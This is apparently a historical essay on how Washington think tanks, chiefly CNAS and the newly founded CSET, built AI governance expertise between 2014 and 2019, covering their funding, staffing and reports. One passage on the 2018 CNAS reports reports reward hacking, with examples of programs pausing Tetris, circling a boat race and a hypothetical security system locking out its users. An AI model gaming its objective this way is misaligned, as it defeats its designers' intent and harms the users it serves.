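# Washington's AI policy think tanks of the late 2010s and their part in building AI governance

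## How AI became a policy subject in Washington, 2014 to 2018

AI governance means the rules, institutions and practices that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence, and also the field that studies them. In the United States, part of that field took shape between about 2017 and 2021 in a few Washington think tanks, chiefly the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CNAS, a defence and foreign policy think tank founded in 2007, added AI to its existing work. CSET opened at Georgetown University in 2019. Both hired researchers and published on AI, and some of those researchers later wrote government policy on it. Observers disagree about whether the country benefited and whose purposes this served. A few years earlier, officials in the Pentagon, the White House and Congress had begun to ask questions about AI that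 few people in Washington had prepared to answer.

### Think tanks and their staff

A think tank is an organisation that researches public policy to inform or influence policymakers. Most in Washington are nonprofits. Their researchers write reports more for officials and congressional staff than for other scholars, brief those officials in private, testify before committees and host events where ministers and generals explain their policies. American tax law bars charities from campaigning for candidates and limits their lobbying, but lets them publish research and recommend policies.

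Think tanks get their money from foundations, rich individuals, companies, government contracts and sometimes foreign governments. Few have an endowment large enough to do without this funding. Funders can affect think tanks' work without dictating conclusions, because they influence which subjects get studied. A multi-year grant for work on AI pays for several years of research by people who might otherwise have studied something else.

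Staff move in and out of government because each new president fills thousands of political posts, and the people who lose those posts need somewhere to work until their party returns. Robert Work, an important figure in the early history of AI in the Pentagon, led CNAS for about a year before he rejoined the Defense Department in 2014, according to his introduction at a Brookings (2016) event. He served as deputy secretary, the department's second-highest civilian post, until 2017 and then returned to CNAS as an adviser. Michèle Flournoy went from a senior Pentagon policy job to the head of CNAS.

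Such careers leave a think tank close to the officials it studies. When the Pentagon announced a technology initiative directed by Work, who had recently been chief executive of CNAS, FitzGerald and Brimley (2014) explained it to journalists on behalf of CNAS in *Press Note* and disclosed that they had worked for him. They were also running a CNAS research project on the initiative, which Flournoy co-chaired. Even so, they warned that the plan might prove to be "merely fodder for talking points".

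### How the Intergovernmental Personnel Act works

People can also enter government without a political appointment. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, universities and some nonprofits can lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, extendable by up to two more. Congress had state and local government mainly in mind, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, noted in *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program* (1989) that since 1975 agencies had used the Act primarily to bring in college and university staff.

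The usual arrangement is a detail, in which a person works for the agency on loan while the home institution remains their employer and continues to pay their salary and benefits. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, the agency may choose whether to reimburse that pay. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, says in its *Intergovernment Personnel Act* that the agency may cover "all, some, or none" of it, and advises that whichever side benefits more should pay the larger share. A nonprofit may therefore use its donors' money to pay the full salary and benefits of someone who works in a federal office. The Act also permits a temporary appointment, which makes the person a federal employee for the period, but the four agencies that GAO examined in its *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) used only details.

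The agency and the home institution agree in writing on who will direct the detailee's work before the assignment starts. The detailee either fills an established post in the agency or takes on duties for a particular project. Some detailees have had authority over permanent staff. NASA officials told GAO that detailees who served as supervisors there handled their subordinates' performance reviews, while the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, did not let detailees supervise at all. Under OPM's current guidance, a detailee may lead a project and assign tasks but may not rate, reward or discipline federal employees.

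Most of the ethics law that binds civil servants also applies to detailees. They may not take part in a matter in which they, or the organisation that sent them, have a financial interest, and some must file financial disclosures. The rules don't cover opinions that detailees share with that organisation, so a researcher who arrives convinced that the government should regulate or restrict some technology breaks no rule by arguing for it inside the agency.

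The eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* makes eligibility simpler for a centre inside a university, as CSET would be, than for a freestanding nonprofit. An accredited university qualifies automatically, but a freestanding nonprofit must show a federal agency that its principal functions include providing advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities. In either case, the person assigned must have held a career position at the home institution for at least 90 days.

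Few people take this route. GAO's figures for the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA and the General Services Administration add up to 519 incoming assignments between fiscal years 2016 and 2020, and such staff never made up as much as 1 percent of any agency's civilian workforce in a year. The true total is probably somewhat higher, because the Defense Department could not account for all its components, and OPM has no complete data for the government as a whole. GAO also found that agencies mostly filled these places through existing relationships, without advertising them. Even a small programme can matter in a specialised field. One of the borrowed staff in GAO's sample managed AI research programmes at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research.

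### The Pentagon's Third Offset

Official interest in AI rose first and most visibly in the Defense Department. On 15 November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Defense Innovation Initiative, which soon became known as the Third Offset Strategy. CNAS's *After Hagel Exit, Innovation Drives Expected to Continue at Pentagon* (2014) credits the idea to Robert Work.

An offset, in this sense, is a technological advantage that makes up for an opponent's strength elsewhere. In the 1950s the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to counter the larger Soviet army in Europe. From the 1970s it relied on stealth and on precision-guided weapons, along with the sensors and networks that direct them. By 2014 Pentagon planners believed that China and Russia were close to matching the United States in guided weapons, and wanted a new advantage.

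Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, told an audience at CNAS what he thought it would be. Advances in AI and autonomy would make possible what he called "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". He listed five components:

- learning systems that sift intelligence for warning signs and respond to attacks too fast for a human operator;
- machines that help commanders decide;
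- wearable electronics and similar aids for soldiers;
- crewed and uncrewed vehicles that operate together;
- semi-autonomous weapons hardened against cyber and electronic attack.

The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, believed that AI had reached an inflection point, but he conceded that nobody could prove this scientifically. He expected the 2017 budget to include $12 billion to $15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test the hypothesis.

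Two points in Work's speech explain why the Pentagon would soon want outside help. He observed that commercial firms were driving progress in AI, so unlike the technologies of the 1970s, it would be available to everyone and any American lead would be temporary. He also said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, but described exceptions for defence at machine speed, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which automatically selects which incoming rockets to ignore. Deciding when to allow such exceptions involves law and ethics as much as engineering.

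### The White House reports of 2016

A separate effort in the Obama White House began from civilian concerns. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, held public workshops and asked for comments, and on 12 October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report surveyed the uses of AI and the questions its progress raises for society and public policy, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, highlighted the conclusion that practitioners must make AI systems governable, open, transparent, understandable and consistent with human values. A companion document set out a plan for federal research funding.

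The October report recommended a study of AI's economic effects, which the White House published on 20 December 2016 as *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*. Officials expected AI to raise productivity and to destroy some jobs while creating others, with uneven effects across regions and levels of education. They proposed investing in AI, training workers for new jobs and helping those it displaced. They also admitted that they could predict little, and that AI might have no large new effect on the economy or might cause a much larger shock. Staff from the economic, domestic policy, budget and science offices contributed to the study.

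By the end of 2016 Washington had two official discussions of AI, with different participants. One centred on Chinese and Russian missiles, and the other on jobs, research and fairness. The discussion of jobs, research and fairness lost its sponsors a month later, when the Obama administration left office. The military discussion had a programme and a budget, and its leading advocate stayed in the Pentagon until the summer of 2017.

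### China's plan, Project Maven and Congress

In April 2017 Work set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, to bring machine learning into military intelligence quickly. Its first task was to analyse drone video. The team released its first algorithms at the end of 2017, according to AIwire's *Evolving AI Debate Shifts to the Battlefield*. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Hoadley and Lucas, 2018) reports that the military was using the project to identify insurgent targets in Iraq and Syria. That paper was written for the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members of Congress.

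Maven also showed how far the Pentagon depended on private firms. Hoadley and Lucas put the department's unclassified AI spending in fiscal year 2016 at just over $600 million, compared with an estimated $20 to 30 billion by American technology companies. Metz (2018), in *Pentagon Wants Silicon Valley's Help on A.I.*, wrote that nobody doubted the military needed the companies, but it was unclear whether their employees would cooperate. Thousands of employees protested at Google, which worked on Maven, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract.

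On 20 July 2017 the Chinese government published its *Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Less than two months later Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. American officials and former officials could now cite China's timetable. In CNAS's *Making the Case for an 'Artificial Intelligence Agency'* (2018), Work paraphrased it as a promise to catch the United States by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. The plan's 2020 goal is to keep pace with the advanced level worldwide, and its 2025 goal is for some Chinese technologies and applications to reach a world-leading level. Neither goal names the United States. Work concluded that the United States needed a national response, though he was unsure that it needed a new agency.

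Congress moved from hearings to legislation within about a year. In December 2017 members introduced companion bills in the House and Senate that would have defined AI in law. In January 2018 the chair of a House Armed Services subcommittee, at a hearing on China's pursuit of emerging technologies, called for a national effort to keep the American lead. Hoadley and Lucas record an objection to more federal funding, that the military should instead make better use of commercial research. In August 2018 President Trump signed the annual defence authorisation act, in which Congress sets Pentagon policy. The act required a senior official to coordinate the department's AI work, created an advisory body called the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and included a new statute on export controls, the legal limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad.

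### A small field, and where its ideas and money came from

The number of people in Washington who worked on AI policy in these years is hard to count, but it seems to have been small. As late as April 2018, Hoadley and Lucas reported that the government had no official definition of AI. Their report was Congress's main briefing on the subject, and Hoadley, its lead author, was an Air Force fellow on loan from the military. The same few names also recur. Gregory Allen, co-author of a 2017 Harvard study of AI and national security that Hoadley and Lucas cite, became an adjunct fellow at CNAS, where Work was about to lead a task force on AI. These examples leave out lawyers and civil servants who dealt with AI under other headings, such as privacy or vehicle safety, but they suggest that a few new full-time researchers would be noticeable.

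Some of the money that later enlarged the field came from people who became interested in AI through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. It grew up around a group of Oxford philosophers from about 2009, and its early members gave mostly to global health charities. Part of the movement later prioritised catastrophic risks from AI, reasoning that a disaster affecting all of humanity would be so bad that even a small chance of it deserves attention, and that hardly anyone was working to prevent it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, made the risks of advanced AI a priority in 2016. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its staff choose causes partly by how neglected they are, so the scarcity of AI experts in Washington was itself a reason to pay to train and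 employ some. Funders call this kind of work field-building, which means developing the people, organisations and shared questions that a new area of work needs.

Oxford also had the most developed research on the subject. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, had founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term survival, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the risks of highly capable AI to a wide public. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, led a group at the institute that studied how states and companies might compete or cooperate over AI, and in August 2018 he published a research agenda for the field. Earlier that year, researchers at the institute and elsewhere, including Paul Scharre of CNAS, had published a report on the malicious uses of AI. AIwire described it as one of the first to address how the same AI techniques serve both civilian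 and harmful ends. The Oxford group looked further ahead than the Pentagon and was less concerned with which country led than with how a race might affect safety. But both wanted people who understood machine learning as well as international security, and few people did.

There are three broad accounts of what the think tanks did next. The first is that they supplied expertise the government needed and could not produce quickly enough on its own. The second is that they carried a funder's agenda into government by paying for the research and for some of the people who then wrote the policy. The third is that they turned AI governance into a contest with China, pushing aside the questions about work, rights and safety that officials had also been asking in 2016.

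## Older think tanks take up AI

Several established think tanks, CNAS most of all, worked on AI before anyone founded a think tank devoted to it. They already had donors, offices and regular contact with officials, so they could begin by assigning the subject to someone on staff.

### CNAS starts an AI programme

On 17 July 2017 CNAS made Paul Scharre director of its Technology and National Security Program, which CNAS (2017) said would focus on AI, autonomy and other emerging technologies. Scharre, a former Army Ranger, had earlier worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, according to his biography on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission website (USCC, *Paul Scharre*, 2023). His predecessor at CNAS, Ben FitzGerald, had left for the staff of the Senate Armed Services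 Committee.

Eight days later CNAS launched its Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative under Scharre. Gregory Allen, co-author of the 2017 Harvard study, took part. Urwitz (2017), in *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative*, wrote that it would study how AI changes conflict and the balance of power, and would advise policymakers on both. China had published its national AI plan five days before the launch. The plan probably did not prompt the initiative, because CNAS had already focused Scharre's programme on AI, and Urwitz's announcement does not mention China.

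China soon became a large part of the work. Elsa Kania, a CNAS researcher who reads Chinese, published a study in 2017 of how the Chinese military hoped to use AI. *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop* (Loss, 2018), a reading list for a meeting at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarised her advice that the United States should educate and attract more talented people, and that its military should prepare for a future in which it may no longer lead in technology. CNAS also held a day-long conference with keynote speeches by Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, and Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet (CNAS, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Summit*).

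Scharre and Allen also contributed to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018), which considered how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. It sorted the dangers into digital, physical and political ones, such as automated phishing, drone attacks and targeted propaganda. The report had 26 authors from 14 institutions and grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford, according to Cussins's *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (2018).

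CNAS was one of five organisations on the cover of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, but its part was modest. The authors appear in order of contribution, with Scharre eighth and Allen thirteenth. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge lead the list, followed by Jack Clark of the AI company OpenAI and Helen Toner, who then worked for Open Philanthropy. When Robert Work praised the report the following month as a CNAS publication, Scharre pointed out that many other institutions had helped write it.

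### The task force and its questions

On 15 March 2018 CNAS (2018) announced a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security. Work and Moore were its co-chairs, Scharre its executive director and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, its research director. It had fourteen other members:

- from companies, Greg Akers of Cisco, Tom Arseneault of the arms maker BAE Systems, Chris Heinz of PNC Bank, Amir Husain of the AI firm SparkCognition, and Shivon Zilis of Neuralink and OpenAI;
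- from universities, Missy Cummings of Duke, Ed Felten of Princeton, Kathleen Fisher of Tufts, Jamil Jaffer of George Mason and Lynne Parker of Tennessee;
- from consulting, Michèle Flournoy, who had left the head of CNAS for her firm WestExec Advisors, and Todd Rosenblum, another former Pentagon official;
- from nonprofits, Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI and Tim Hwang of the Harvard-MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative.

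Allen, Kania and Brendan McCord made up the research team. Felten, Parker and Lyons had all worked on the Obama administration's AI policy, so the task force included some people from the civilian discussion of 2016. It had no members from trade unions or civil liberties organisations.

SparkCognition joined as a partner, though CNAS did not say whether the company paid for any of the work. Husain told reporters that the company already had contracts with the Defense Department, including one with the Air Force on decision-making. He also complained that young companies found it very hard to win defence contracts and security clearances, and asked the department to make this easier. One of the task force's subjects was changing how the government buys AI, so Husain was helping to advise on changes that stood to benefit his company. CNAS was open about his role, and his complaint resembled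 what Work had been saying about commercial technology since 2015.

At the launch, according to CNAS's *Transcript* (2018), Scharre listed five subjects for the task force:

- how the United States could remain a leader in AI research, with help from education policy;
- how to give federal agencies the contracts, tools and staff to use AI that companies develop;
- how to prepare for hostile uses, such as automated accounts that spread disinformation and homemade drones that carry explosives;
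- how to make the government's own uses safe, and keep them within the laws of war and of privacy;
- how to manage economic change, including changes in work, so that the country stays competitive.

Work compared AI with the space race. He also asked how the United States should organise itself for this competition and how it might persuade more young people to study machine learning. In his opening remarks he asked whether the country should have a national AI agency, and later in the briefing he said it should. He expected the task force to need 18 months.

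A reporter asked Work whether the United States was falling behind China. The head of DARPA had recently said it was still ahead. Work replied that he would never approach a competition on that assumption, and that Americans should act as though the two countries were level. This was a rule for planning that did not depend on the evidence about either country's progress. He also said the task force would not treat AI as an arms race, but he called China the "pacing competitor", the rival against which the United States should measure itself.

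Husain wanted a much larger federal budget and compared American government spending of about $1.2 billion a year with Chinese spending of $150 billion. The Chinese figure seems to be a misreading. In a CNAS report that July, Horowitz and his co-authors wrote that China wanted its whole AI industry to reach about $150 billion by 2030. The following year, CNAS researchers wrote that nobody could give a full annual figure for Chinese government spending.

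Scharre told reporters that the task force's members would inform CNAS's own reports and need not agree on recommendations, since he had deliberately chosen people with different views. Work, however, hoped the task force would make recommendations. Scharre's arrangement made it easier to recruit people who disagreed, but left it unclear which members supported what CNAS published.

### The 2018 reports

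CNAS published three reports in the summer of 2018. The first, Scharre and Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on 19 June and was written for policymakers who knew little about the technology. Much of it explains how machine learning works. A programmer shows the system many labelled pictures of apples and tomatoes, for example, and it learns to tell them apart without being given rules. Scharre and Horowitz stressed that such systems are narrow. A system that beats people at one task may fail suddenly when conditions change, and its users may be unable to find out why.

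They also described AI safety problems that few people in national security had heard of. One is reward hacking, in which a system meets the letter of its goal in a way its designers did not want. A program that played Tetris learned to pause the game just before it lost, and another, in a boat race, circled to collect points and never finished the course. In Scharre and Horowitz's security example, a program assigned to keep malicious software off a network might lock out the human users, because people often let such software in. They took this reasoning from AI safety researchers, including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and presented it to officials who were beginning to buy AI systems.

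Work listed the task force's topics again in his preface. He included the first four of Scharre's subjects but left out economic change, although he mentioned fears about jobs elsewhere in the preface. The omission might mean little, but it fitted the project, which treated AI chiefly as a question of national power.

CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018) followed on 10 July and covered uses of AI in fields such as cybersecurity, intelligence, defence and diplomacy. The third report, CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), came out on 25 July. Horowitz and his co-authors compared AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine, technologies that changed whole economies and therefore armies. Britain gained from the first industrial revolution because it led in both the technology and the organisations that used it, and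 they expected something similar with AI. They proposed several possible sources of national strength:

- the right kind of data for a given task;
- skilled people;
- compute, meaning the computing power that trains and runs AI systems;
- organisations able to use the technology;
- cooperation between companies and the state;
- a willingness to act, which privacy rules might limit.

The paper focused particularly on compute. Training an AI system takes a great deal of specialised hardware, but running it takes far less, so a country without the best chips may struggle to build an advanced system yet could still use one that somebody else has trained and released. How far AI spreads would then depend partly on whether its developers choose to share it.

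Horowitz and his co-authors also warned that intense competition might lead governments and companies to neglect safety in order to be first. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, had given a related warning a few weeks earlier in the CNAS paper *Technology Roulette*. Horowitz and his co-authors did not conclude that the United States should stop competing. They wanted it to have a national AI strategy, spend more on research, including safety research, and hire teams to test AI systems by attacking them before agencies used them. They also asked for better help for displaced workers, visas for skilled foreigners, rules on data, limits on exports of sensitive technology and international norms for military AI. Their recommendations went beyond weapons and China, but most were too general to cost or to write into a bill.

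### *The American AI Century*

CNAS researchers became more specific in *The American AI Century* (2019), published on 17 December 2019. When CNAS presented the report in January 2020, Scharre named Martijn Rasser, Megan Lamberth and Ainikki Riikonen as its main authors and said it made 25 recommendations, according to CNAS's *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event* (2020). The CNAS team supported President Trump's February 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI but objected that it set no budgets.

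They called for $25 billion a year in federal spending on AI research by fiscal year 2025, about five times the total for 2020. In 2020 the government expected to spend roughly $4 billion on unclassified defence AI and had asked for nearly $1 billion for civilian AI. They described the increase as affordable because it would equal less than 19 percent of the president's requested unclassified research budget. By their own figures, however, the Manhattan Project had cost $23 billion in 2018 dollars over five years, so the government would have spent more on AI research in a single year than on the whole project. They wanted most of the new money to go to risky basic science that companies had little reason to fund.

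More than half of the country's top AI researchers were foreign nationals, but the law allowed only 85,000 new H-1B visas a year for skilled workers, and applications had reached 236,000 in 2017. The authors asked Congress to raise the limit and to remove it for people with advanced degrees. They also proposed a new visa for foreign graduate students in AI. Students would pass a security check and promise to work in the United States for ten years after graduating. They would be free to change employers and could then become permanent residents or citizens.

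But they also wanted to stop China from acquiring American technology. They proposed that consular officials be able to refuse visas to people who showed signs of being spies, starting with researchers employed by the Chinese military. They recognised that this could lead to racial profiling and recommended that investigators focus on methods of theft and particular technologies. Husain, who had come to the United States as a foreign student, had argued at the 2018 launch that America gained so much from foreign students, including those who went home, that limiting their access to universities would be a mistake.

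The recommendation that most affected later policy concerned semiconductor manufacturing equipment, the machines that make computer chips. China imported most of its advanced chips and wanted to make its own, but it needed foreign machines to do so. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had about 90 percent of the market, and one Dutch company was the only supplier of the machines required for the newest chips. The reasoning was that a ban on sales by the United States alone would leave China other suppliers, while a joint ban by all three governments would leave it no easy way around.

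They wrote that controls on the chips themselves, by contrast, should be rare and aimed at particular companies with links to the Chinese military. They acknowledged that Chinese orders accounted for much of the equipment industry's recent growth and helped pay for its research, so they recommended more federal research spending to make up for the loss.

Few of the 25 proposals were restrictive. Most involved spending money, training or admitting people, improving the government's use of AI or setting standards. But the authors justified nearly all of them by the need to stay ahead, and journalists repeated that reason. Knight (2019) wrote in the *Wired* article *Washington Must Bet Big on AI or Lose Its Global Clout* that without these measures the United States risked falling behind China.

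The evidence that the United States was falling behind was mixed. In 2017 American start-ups received less than half of the world's investment in AI start-ups for the first time, and Chinese start-ups received the most. But five big American technology companies spent $80.5 billion on research of all kinds in 2018, while Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent together spent $9.1 billion.

### How the task force ended

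The project was planned for 18 months but lasted about five years. In August 2021 Sarah Sewall, an executive at IQT, a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, joined Work as co-chair, and Rasser became executive director, according to CNAS (2021). Moore, who had gone to Google to run its cloud AI business, was no longer listed.

The group now had 31 members besides the co-chairs and director, and half of the original fourteen had left, including Husain. The new members included Miles Brundage of OpenAI, the lead author of the malicious-use report; Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run Project Maven; and Dewey Murdick, the director of CSET. Hwang, an original member, was by then at CSET too. The larger group had more people from companies that sold to the Pentagon, including Lockheed Martin, Leidos, Deloitte and Booz Allen. It also had researchers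 such as Jessica Cussins Newman of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

CNAS's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security* dates the task force to 2018–2023. The wider initiative also ran a project on AI and international stability, which looked for measures rival countries could take to avoid an accidental war, according to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. Open Philanthropy helped fund CNAS's work on technological risk, and the centre's general donors included defence contractors such as Northrop Grumman.

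### CSIS and other defence institutions

Other think tanks did less on AI in these years, or did it for different reasons. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), founded in 1962 and one of the largest foreign policy think tanks in Washington, published two studies in 2018. The first, *A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States*, appeared in March, before any of the three CNAS reports. William Carter of CSIS led it in partnership with Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that sells technology services to the government. The study examined how the federal government should support AI, which it called machine intelligence, while limiting the risks.

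The second study was about what the military and intelligence agencies would need to use AI well. CSIS's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* describes round tables with people from the defence community and a final report due on 5 November 2018. The researchers emphasised what an algorithm depends on, such as reliable data and networks, trained staff and ethical rules. They thought most organisations had spent far too little on these and would have to catch up before AI could help them.

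Thales USA, the American branch of a French defence electronics company, paid for that study and could expect to gain if the government spent more on the systems around AI. The conclusion was still reasonable and had good independent evidence behind it, since Pentagon officials had found that collecting and labelling data was a large part of the work on Maven. The sponsor's influence is easier to see in the choice of question. The study started from the assumption that the armed forces should adopt AI and looked for what stood in the way.

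The Atlantic Council, a think tank founded in 1961 to support the alliance between the United States and Europe, also treated AI as a matter of national strategy. In a memo written after May 2018, it argued that China had more data, weaker privacy protections and a government that could compel companies to cooperate. It called the White House's AI summit and the Pentagon's planned AI centre insufficient and urged a strategy covering the whole government. A former defense secretary repeated the complaint in the foreword to the council's *A Candle in the Dark* (2019), written more than a year later, after Trump's executive order.

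### Brookings, New America and the Center for Data Innovation

Brookings, a think tank founded in 1916, works on both domestic and foreign policy. In April 2018 Darrell West, who ran its technology centre, and John Allen, its president and a retired Marine general, published a long essay on AI in finance, health care, criminal justice, transport, cities and defence. They asked for a federal advisory committee and better access to data for researchers, and said the government should take complaints about biased algorithms seriously. They thought regulators should set broad principles and not try to control particular algorithms.

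Brookings had ties to both the defence discussion and industry. Allen and Husain wrote about AI and the speed of future warfare in 2017, and a year later CNAS recruited Husain to its task force. Microsoft supported Brookings's initiative on AI and emerging technology, while Amazon, Facebook and Google gave Brookings general support. Brookings disclosed this funding in articles and stated that donors did not influence its findings.

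New America, founded in 1999, supported DigiChina, a project begun in 2017 to translate and explain Chinese government documents on technology. Graham Webster edited it, and the specialists who helped start it included Rogier Creemers, Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks. Within two weeks of China releasing its AI plan, they published a full English translation online, with Kania among the translators. American officials could then compare what Work and others said about the plan with its text.

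New America, which hosted DigiChina, counted Google and the family of Eric Schmidt, its former board chair, among its large donors. In August 2017 the *New York Times* reported that New America had dismissed Barry Lynn, who led its research on monopolies, after he praised a European fine on Google. Anne-Marie Slaughter, its president, denied that Google was involved and blamed Lynn's behaviour towards colleagues. The dispute did not concern DigiChina, but it showed how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a donor has affected a decision.

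The Center for Data Innovation, founded in 2013 and directed by Daniel Castro, was part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies. It generally argued that the government should encourage the use of data and be slow to regulate. In December 2018 it too called for a national AI strategy. In August 2019 it compared the United States, China and the European Union on talent, research, business development, adoption, data and hardware. Out of 100 points, the United States received 44.2, China 32.3 and the European Union 23.5, though China led in adoption and data. The scores depended on how Castro and his co-authors weighted each measure, but the comparison at least tried to test who was ahead, which others usually took for granted.

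| Organisation | Founded | Lead people on AI | Funders and partners | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2007 | Paul Scharre, Robert Work, Michael Horowitz | SparkCognition (partner); Open Philanthropy and defence companies among its donors | How should the United States respond to AI as a national security problem? |
| CSIS | 1962 | William Carter | Booz Allen Hamilton (partner); Thales USA | What do the government and the military need in order to use AI well? |
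| Brookings | 1916 | Darrell West, John Allen | Microsoft; general support from Amazon, Facebook and Google | How should government promote and regulate AI across society? |
| New America (DigiChina) | 1999 (project 2017) | Graham Webster, Rogier Creemers, Paul Triolo, Samm Sacks | New America's donors, including Google and the Schmidt family | What do China's technology policies say? |
| Center for Data Innovation | 2013 | Daniel Castro | Its parent foundation, which technology companies help to fund | Which policies would speed up the use of data and AI? |

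### Where the agendas differed

Nearly all of these organisations wanted a national AI strategy, more research money or both, but they differed over what a strategy was for. CNAS, CSIS and the Atlantic Council saw it mainly as a way to keep a military and economic advantage. The Center for Data Innovation cared most about economic competition and about sparing American companies from rules that might slow them down. Brookings was the closest of the five in the table to the 2016 White House reports, which combined growth, jobs and fairness.

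Researchers also disagreed about military AI, including those at institutions that worked closely with the armed forces. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, a research organisation that began as an Air Force project in the 1940s, held workshops on AI and nuclear war. According to Loss, they concluded that even modest progress in AI could make nuclear deterrence less stable by 2040. If so, the first country to adopt a new system may not gain by it. The third CNAS report of 2018 warns about neglecting safety in an AI race and also argues for leading that race.

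Civil liberties had the least support. CNAS authors condemned Chinese surveillance and, in 2019, proposed export rules to stop American research from contributing to abuses abroad. They treated privacy at home as a legal duty for agencies, but also as a possible disadvantage. Husain told the 2018 briefing that China's freedom to install five million cameras gave it better data for training AI, and that the United States should build equally valuable data sets that did not conflict with its values. Brookings wrote more about bias in American courts and companies. Privacy groups such as EPIC, which had no representatives on the task force, argued directly against surveillance.

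Knowledge of China was the scarcest resource. Many authors cited the 2017 plan, but few could read it in Chinese, and the same few specialists appeared repeatedly. Kania, for one, worked with both CNAS and DigiChina. In 2018 she argued that "arms race" was too simple a description of the competition, and Work partly agreed. Her research depended on Chinese documents that anyone could obtain, but few people in Washington yet read them full-time.

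## The founding of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start a think tank on technology and security. Georgetown announced the Center for Security and Emerging Technology on 28 February. The grant was large enough to let it hire dozens of people. Some would read Chinese documents full-time, in the same office as data scientists, lawyers and former intelligence officers. Helen Toner, one of its founders, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025) that when people heard about plans for a whole organisation, they asked whether that meant four people.

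### Jason Matheny and the choice of Georgetown

CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for American intelligence agencies, much as DARPA does for the Pentagon. Earlier he had worked at Oxford, Princeton and the World Bank and co-founded two biotechnology companies, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*. He had also worked on civilian AI policy, co-chairing the task force that wrote the 2016 federal research plan, the companion to *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, according to Georgetown University's launch announcement. While running CSET, he served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI).

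In Georgetown University's launch interview, *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, Matheny explained why he wanted such a centre. In government he had to decide which technologies the country should develop, which it should expect from others and which called for countermeasures, usually with less analysis than he would have liked. Sometimes there was no time, sometimes he could not reach the right experts, and sometimes technologists and analysts worked too far apart to help each other. He thought AI made the problem worse, because officials' interest had grown quickly over the previous four years and think tanks had struggled to keep up. He was making the case for his own organisation, but the 2018 work at CNAS and CSIS fits his description, since both relied on a few researchers and on outside advisers who had other jobs.

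Matheny was wary of exaggeration about AI. He said he worried more about the fragility of current systems than about their power, because anyone with an undergraduate's knowledge of computer science could break or fool most of them. CSET would spend its first two years on AI and then take up other technologies.

Georgetown said it had beaten several other leading universities to host the centre. Matheny gave as reasons its School of Foreign Service, its security studies programme and the number of its graduates who worked in policy. Location also mattered. CSET's offices would be beside Georgetown's law school, close enough to the Capitol for staff to meet legislators and their aides easily. Being at a university would also make it easier to lend staff to federal agencies, though neither Matheny nor Georgetown mentioned this.

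On launch day, Muehlhauser, who had examined the proposal, announced the grant for Open Philanthropy in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019). Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the foundation's reasons, many of which concern Matheny personally. Foundation staff had asked unnamed leaders in defence, intelligence and policy about him and concluded that those leaders respected him. The staff thought he paid unusual attention to the risks of new technology. They also thought he shared their interest in doing as much good as possible at the lowest cost, and pointed to his years in global health and to New Harvest, a nonprofit he had co-founded. That interest is close to the definition of effective altruism, though the foundation did not use the term.

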